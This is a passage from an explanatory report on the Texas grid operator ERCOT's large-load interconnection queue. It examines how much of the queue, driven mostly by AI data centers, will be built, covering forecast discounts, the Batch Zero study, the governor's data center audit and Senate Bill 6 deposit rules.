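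AI probably accounts for most of the growth. Conventional data centers also grew after 2022, but they can't plausibly explain an increase from 15 to 357 GW in about three years. If none of the 15 GW in the early 2023 survey was for AI, and demand for conventional computing has since tripled, conventional data centers would account for about 46 GW, or an eighth of the data center load in the queue in March 2026. The size of the requests also suggests AI, since few other uses of computing need 1 GW at one site.

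For an individual project, the label is less reliable. A developer can apply before finding a tenant and may not know whether the building will be used for training AI models or running ordinary business software. Some AI load may also be missing from the data center category, because a site that applied as a cryptocurrency mine can switch to AI later.

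## How much of the queue is expected to be built

ERCOT has not settled on an estimate of how much of the queue developers will build. Its records contain three partial indicators: the power that approved sites use, the load ERCOT includes in its demand forecast, and the projects that qualify for Batch Zero, the first group it will study together.

### Consumption at approved sites

By March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to energize, and the monthly peaks of those sites added up to 3,883 MW, or 43%, according to a presentation by Navarro Catalan dated March 13, 2026. The month on the slide is March 2025, which must be an error, because a year before the presentation the approved load was only about 6,300 MW, according to Patrick Gravois of ERCOT, writing for ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers. A news account that calls all 9,042 MW "connected" gives a figure more than twice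 what the sites were drawing.

Measured by each site's all-time peak, about 65% of approved load was in use in both May 2024 and April 2026, although approved load doubled between those dates. The 43% is measured differently, so it does not show a decline from 2024. The 2024 share is of 4,479 MW approved, going by the zone figures in ERCOT's *LLI Queue Status Update* (2024). For April 2026, ERCOT (2026) counted 5.9 GW in use and another 3.2 GW that it had approved but not seen in operation. Gravois noted that most of the approved load in early 2025 was cryptocurrency mines and traditional data centers, so the 65% may be a poor guide to AI campuses.

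Of the 445.8 GW that ERCOT listed in the queue in April, 321 GW, or 72%, had no studies submitted. Another 93.7 GW was under review, and 22 GW had met the requirements that come between review and approval to energize.

The next approvals could widen the gap between approved load and actual consumption. In August 2026, 17 data centers and mines had finished every step except the final approval, according to ERCOT (2026). Their combined peak demand is expected to reach 6,608 MW over five years. If ERCOT approved them all at once, approved load would rise to nearly 16 GW, with little immediate change in consumption.

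### How requests enter the demand forecast

ERCOT's long-term load forecast estimates the peak demand of the whole grid, including homes and existing businesses, so it cannot be compared directly with the queue total. Transmission providers supply most of the information about new large loads. They report projects with signed contracts, and they can add others if one of their officers signs a letter attesting to the load.

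The letters stem from House Bill 5066, a 2023 Texas law that told the PUCT to consider load without a signed agreement when it judges the need for a new line. ERCOT then changed its rules to match, as Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) explained to its board in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*. A provider needs "quantifiable evidence" of the growth, but it also has a financial interest in showing growth, because utilities earn a regulated return on the lines they build.

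For the forecast year 2030, the number of projects with officer letters rose from 92 in the 2024 survey to 281 in 2025. Contracted projects rose from 64 to 132. Part of the increase came from better reporting, since 17 providers answered in 2025 and only seven in 2024.

Using these loads at face value gave alarming results. ERCOT's December 2024 report on supply and demand showed a reserve margin of minus 6.2% for one critical hour in summer 2026, meaning too little power to meet the forecast demand. In April 2025 ERCOT announced three discounts, which it then took to the PUCT in filings that May and June:

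- It delayed all new large loads by 180 days. Projects due from 2022 to 2024 had started about 220 days late on average.
- It cut new data centers to 49.8% of the requested load, the share that data centers due in those years had actually used.
- It cut loads with only an officer letter to 55.4%. Of the letter-backed load due in 2024, that share was in service by February 2025.

The second and third cuts multiply. A 1,000 MW data center with only an officer letter counts as 1,000 × 0.498 × 0.554, or about 276 MW. Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, gives the same calculation for a 100 MW site and describes a milder version for planning transmission lines, which the PUCT approved on June 5, 2025. It has no delay and counts contracted load in full. For a 1,000 MW data center due on January 1, 2028, the three methods give:

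| Backing | Providers' forecast | ERCOT's adjusted forecast | Version for planning lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 1,000 MW in January 2028 | 498 MW in late June 2028 | 1,000 MW in January 2028 |
| Officer letter only | 1,000 MW in January 2028 | 276 MW in late June 2028 | 276 MW in January 2028 |

Texas RE's *Large Load Trends* reports that the discounts cut the 2031 forecast for the whole grid from 218 to 145 GW. The planning version was 150 to 156 GW. ERCOT was more cautious when estimating revenue from the fee that funds it. It assumed a full-year delay for new loads and counted only 20% of the energy from officer-letter projects. The same 1,000 MW data center would then count for about a tenth of the energy it had requested.

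These percentages are rough. A project due in December 2024 had only about two months to start before ERCOT checked, and ERCOT counted late projects the same as abandoned ones. Since ERCOT also assumes a 180-day delay for every project, it may be counting delays twice. On the other hand, data centers from 2022 to 2024 were mostly much smaller than the campuses now in the queue, and a gigawatt site could use a smaller share of the power it requested.

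### The 2026 forecast

On April 15, 2026, ERCOT filed a preliminary forecast of 367,790 MW by 2032, more than four times the record peak at the time. But Vegas said in ERCOT's announcement (2026), "We believe this forecast to be higher than expected future load growth." PUCT officials agreed two days later, according to The Texas Tribune.

For summer 2026, its first year, the long-term forecast projected demand of about 112 GW, while ERCOT's separate projection was 90.5 to 98 GW, Utility Dive reported. The provisional peak was 91.1 GW, near the bottom of ERCOT's range, so the long-term forecast was more than 20% too high within months of its filing.

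ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the PUCT two ways to correct the forecast. The first would apply a success rate, measured on computing loads that customers had expected to start by March 1, 2026. The second would count the load that qualified for Batch Zero. ERCOT preferred the second because the Batch Zero study would lead to actual transmission projects. On June 18 the PUCT chose that option but counted only load in the most mature category.

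Later forecasts will follow a stricter rule, which took effect on March 1, 2026. After this year, ERCOT can include a large load in its forecast only if the customer has signed an interconnection agreement that meets the standards under Senate Bill 6, according to Vegas. An officer's letter will no longer be enough. The queue total will still include projects with no agreement, so the gap between the forecast and the queue may grow.

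### How Batch Zero sorts the projects

Under the old process, an approved study reserved no capacity for the project, so new applications nearby kept forcing restudies. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) called the process "inadequate". After a batch study, ERCOT reserves the capacity it has allocated to each project.

In its June newsletter, ERCOT (2026) divided projects into three categories. Base load projects are mature and fully studied, and they receive all the capacity they requested without another study. Studied load projects compete for the remaining capacity, and ERCOT decides how many megawatts each can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. Excluded load projects must wait for a later batch.

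An allocation does not yet commit a customer to build. *Batch Study Update* (Billo, 2026) describes a "commitment gate" after the study, where each customer must sign an agreement, put up money and accept the megawatts and dates ERCOT offers. ERCOT automatically drops customers that refuse and repeats the study for the rest. It planned to publish the resulting transmission plan in fall 2027.

On August 19, 2026, Vegas gave a Texas House committee a preliminary count, using data from July 28.

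| Position in Batch Zero | Projects | Load (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Removed for lack of a dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| No qualifying study | 315 | 274 |
| Sum | 688 | 498 |

Vegas put the eligible load at about 205 GW, 1 GW more than the sum of the rounded rows. A dynamic model is a technical description of how a site will behave on the grid, including during a fault. Submitting one was enough to stay eligible in July, but of the 290 models ERCOT had reviewed by August 20, it initially found about 18% acceptable.

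The sum is 24 GW higher than the 474 GW that Governor Greg Abbott cited on August 3, and ERCOT has not published an explanation for the difference. Leaving out the 20 GW without models would nearly close the gap, but those projects were still in the queue after losing their place in Batch Zero. The governor's number may also come from an earlier count, or the Batch Zero data may include load that the public total omits, such as demand due after the last year that total covers. Eligible load is 41% of the larger total and 43% of the smaller one, so the choice between them makes little difference.

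The 205 GW is well above the "roughly 100+ GW" that ERCOT had expected in June to qualify. As of April, ERCOT had received only about 125 GW of projects with studies, so the providers probably submitted many more before the July deadlines. In June, analysts at Enverus, an energy data company, had estimated that only 55 of 197 listed projects, totaling 21.7 GW, would qualify (Haubert, 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*).

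Base load is a better guide to what developers will build than the whole eligible group. It ranges from 65 GW to 90 GW, with the higher figure assuming that all the undecided projects join. Applying the 49.8% discount gives actual demand of about 32 to 45 GW, or 7% to 9% of the 474 GW queue. This is only an illustration, because base load includes sites that are already running and some that are not data centers, and studied projects would add to the total.

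### The governor's audit

Abbott's letter told ERCOT and the PUCT to audit every data center in the interconnection process before letting any more advance. He asked about ownership, public subsidies, power and water use, and effects on neighbors, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). The law firm, which advises developers, stressed that the order was not a moratorium on building. But ERCOT stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to energize, including the 17 that needed only that approval.

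ERCOT sent transmission providers provisional results on September 3. Under ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), a project could keep its place only if it passed verification and fixed any faults in its model. ERCOT had moved some projects from base load to studied load, which may lower the July figure of 65 GW. Developers had three business days to challenge such a change, according to *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts.

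The audit covers more than 400 data centers, including sites from 25 to 75 MW, which are too small for the queue (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT plans to inspect some of the base-load sites whose developers want power before April 2027, and can ask developers for contracts and purchase orders to support their attestations. It intends to file two reports, one on eligibility and one on community impact, on December 10, 2026, a week before the PUCT meets. Neither had appeared by December 5.

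Even a harsh audit might not shrink the queue much. ERCOT plans to disqualify projects from Batch Zero if they fail the audit or do not respond, which could leave them in the queue for a later batch. Abbott went further in his letter and demanded that the state refuse to connect violators.

The delay also affects real projects. ERCOT will miss its April 9, 2027 deadline for the study results, according to its general counsel, Chad Seely (Utility Dive, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026). The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could hold up 49.8 GW of data center load (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). The match with ERCOT's 49.8% discount is a coincidence.

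### Deposits and duplicate requests

Senate Bill 6 targets cheap applications. Under the standards the PUCT proposed to carry out the law, a customer would have to show control of its site, disclose similar requests elsewhere and put up $50,000 per MW. A 1,000 MW campus would require $50 million, and the developer could recover only 20% of it at the first stage. A developer who applied at four such sites but meant to build at one would tie up $200 million and lose $120 million on the other three.

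This should remove many duplicates, but perhaps not at once. The deposit is part of an intermediate agreement, so a developer who has not reached that point could still hold a place in the queue for little money. A large technology company might also accept the loss to keep its options open. Disclosure would let ERCOT see which projects overlap and publish a total that counts each of them once, although it wouldn't forbid a second request.

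The PUCT published the standards as a proposal on March 12, 2026, and does not appear to have adopted them. In its April comments, ERCOT (2026) kept them as entry criteria for Batch Zero despite the utility AEP's objection that tying the criteria to an unfinished rule created regulatory risk. Batch Zero applicants on some paths therefore already have to disclose similar requests and prove site control, although an option to buy the land is enough to prove site control.

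### Competing readings of the total

Utilities have the strongest evidence that the queue reflects real demand. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that AEP Texas had contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030, 88% of it from data centers and cryptocurrency customers. Walton (2026) reports in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* that CenterPoint expected its load to grow 50% by the end of 2029 and thought 14 GW of its requests would qualify for Batch Zero. Both companies profit from building for growth and have reason to show investors a long list of customers. Still, a signed contract costs a customer more than an application does, and AEP's contracts alone equal almost half of the grid's record peak. AEP cautions that the timing of the new load depends on the supply of power.

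Vegas also considers the growth real, though he rejects the forecast based on it. "Texas is experiencing exceptional growth and development," he said in April. ERCOT has to prepare for new customers without deterring them, and it is held responsible if the grid runs short of power. In its June announcement of Batch Zero, ERCOT acknowledged that not every request leads to a finished project (ERCOT, 2026).

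The argument that cheap applications have inflated the count rests on incentives and on the experience of utilities. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* described utilities as flooded with speculative requests, but nobody has published a count of the duplicates. The Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) argues that ERCOT will not approve all the load it has assumed. The group campaigns against fossil fuels and has reason to resist forecasts that justify new gas plants. Developers with advanced projects also benefit from a stricter count, because each weak request that leaves frees capacity for them. Patel reported that Skybox and Mara were among the operators that promised to meet Abbott's standards within a week of his letter, and power companies endorsed the batch process.

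Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability, is concerned about the projects in the queue that will be built. Its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* counted 15.9 GW of new load with approved studies and another 51 GW under review that could connect by the end of 2028. Even a tenth of the 474 GW queue would add 47 GW of demand, about half the 2026 peak.

ERCOT's *MORA August 2026* (2026) put the chance of a grid emergency at 5.96% in the riskiest evening hour, below the 10% ERCOT treats as elevated, and named newly energized large loads as a growing factor in that risk. In June ERCOT also identified four groups of large loads that could together drop more than 3,200 MW during a fault. None had reached its danger level, but they could if every approved site ran at full capacity.

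If planners overestimate load, utilities could build lines for campuses that never open and recover the cost from other customers, including households. Consumer advocates therefore also have a reason to want the queue checked. Batch Zero should reduce this risk by basing the final plan on customers who have committed money. Until the commitment gate, however, ERCOT will study 205 GW of eligible load, more than twice its record peak demand.
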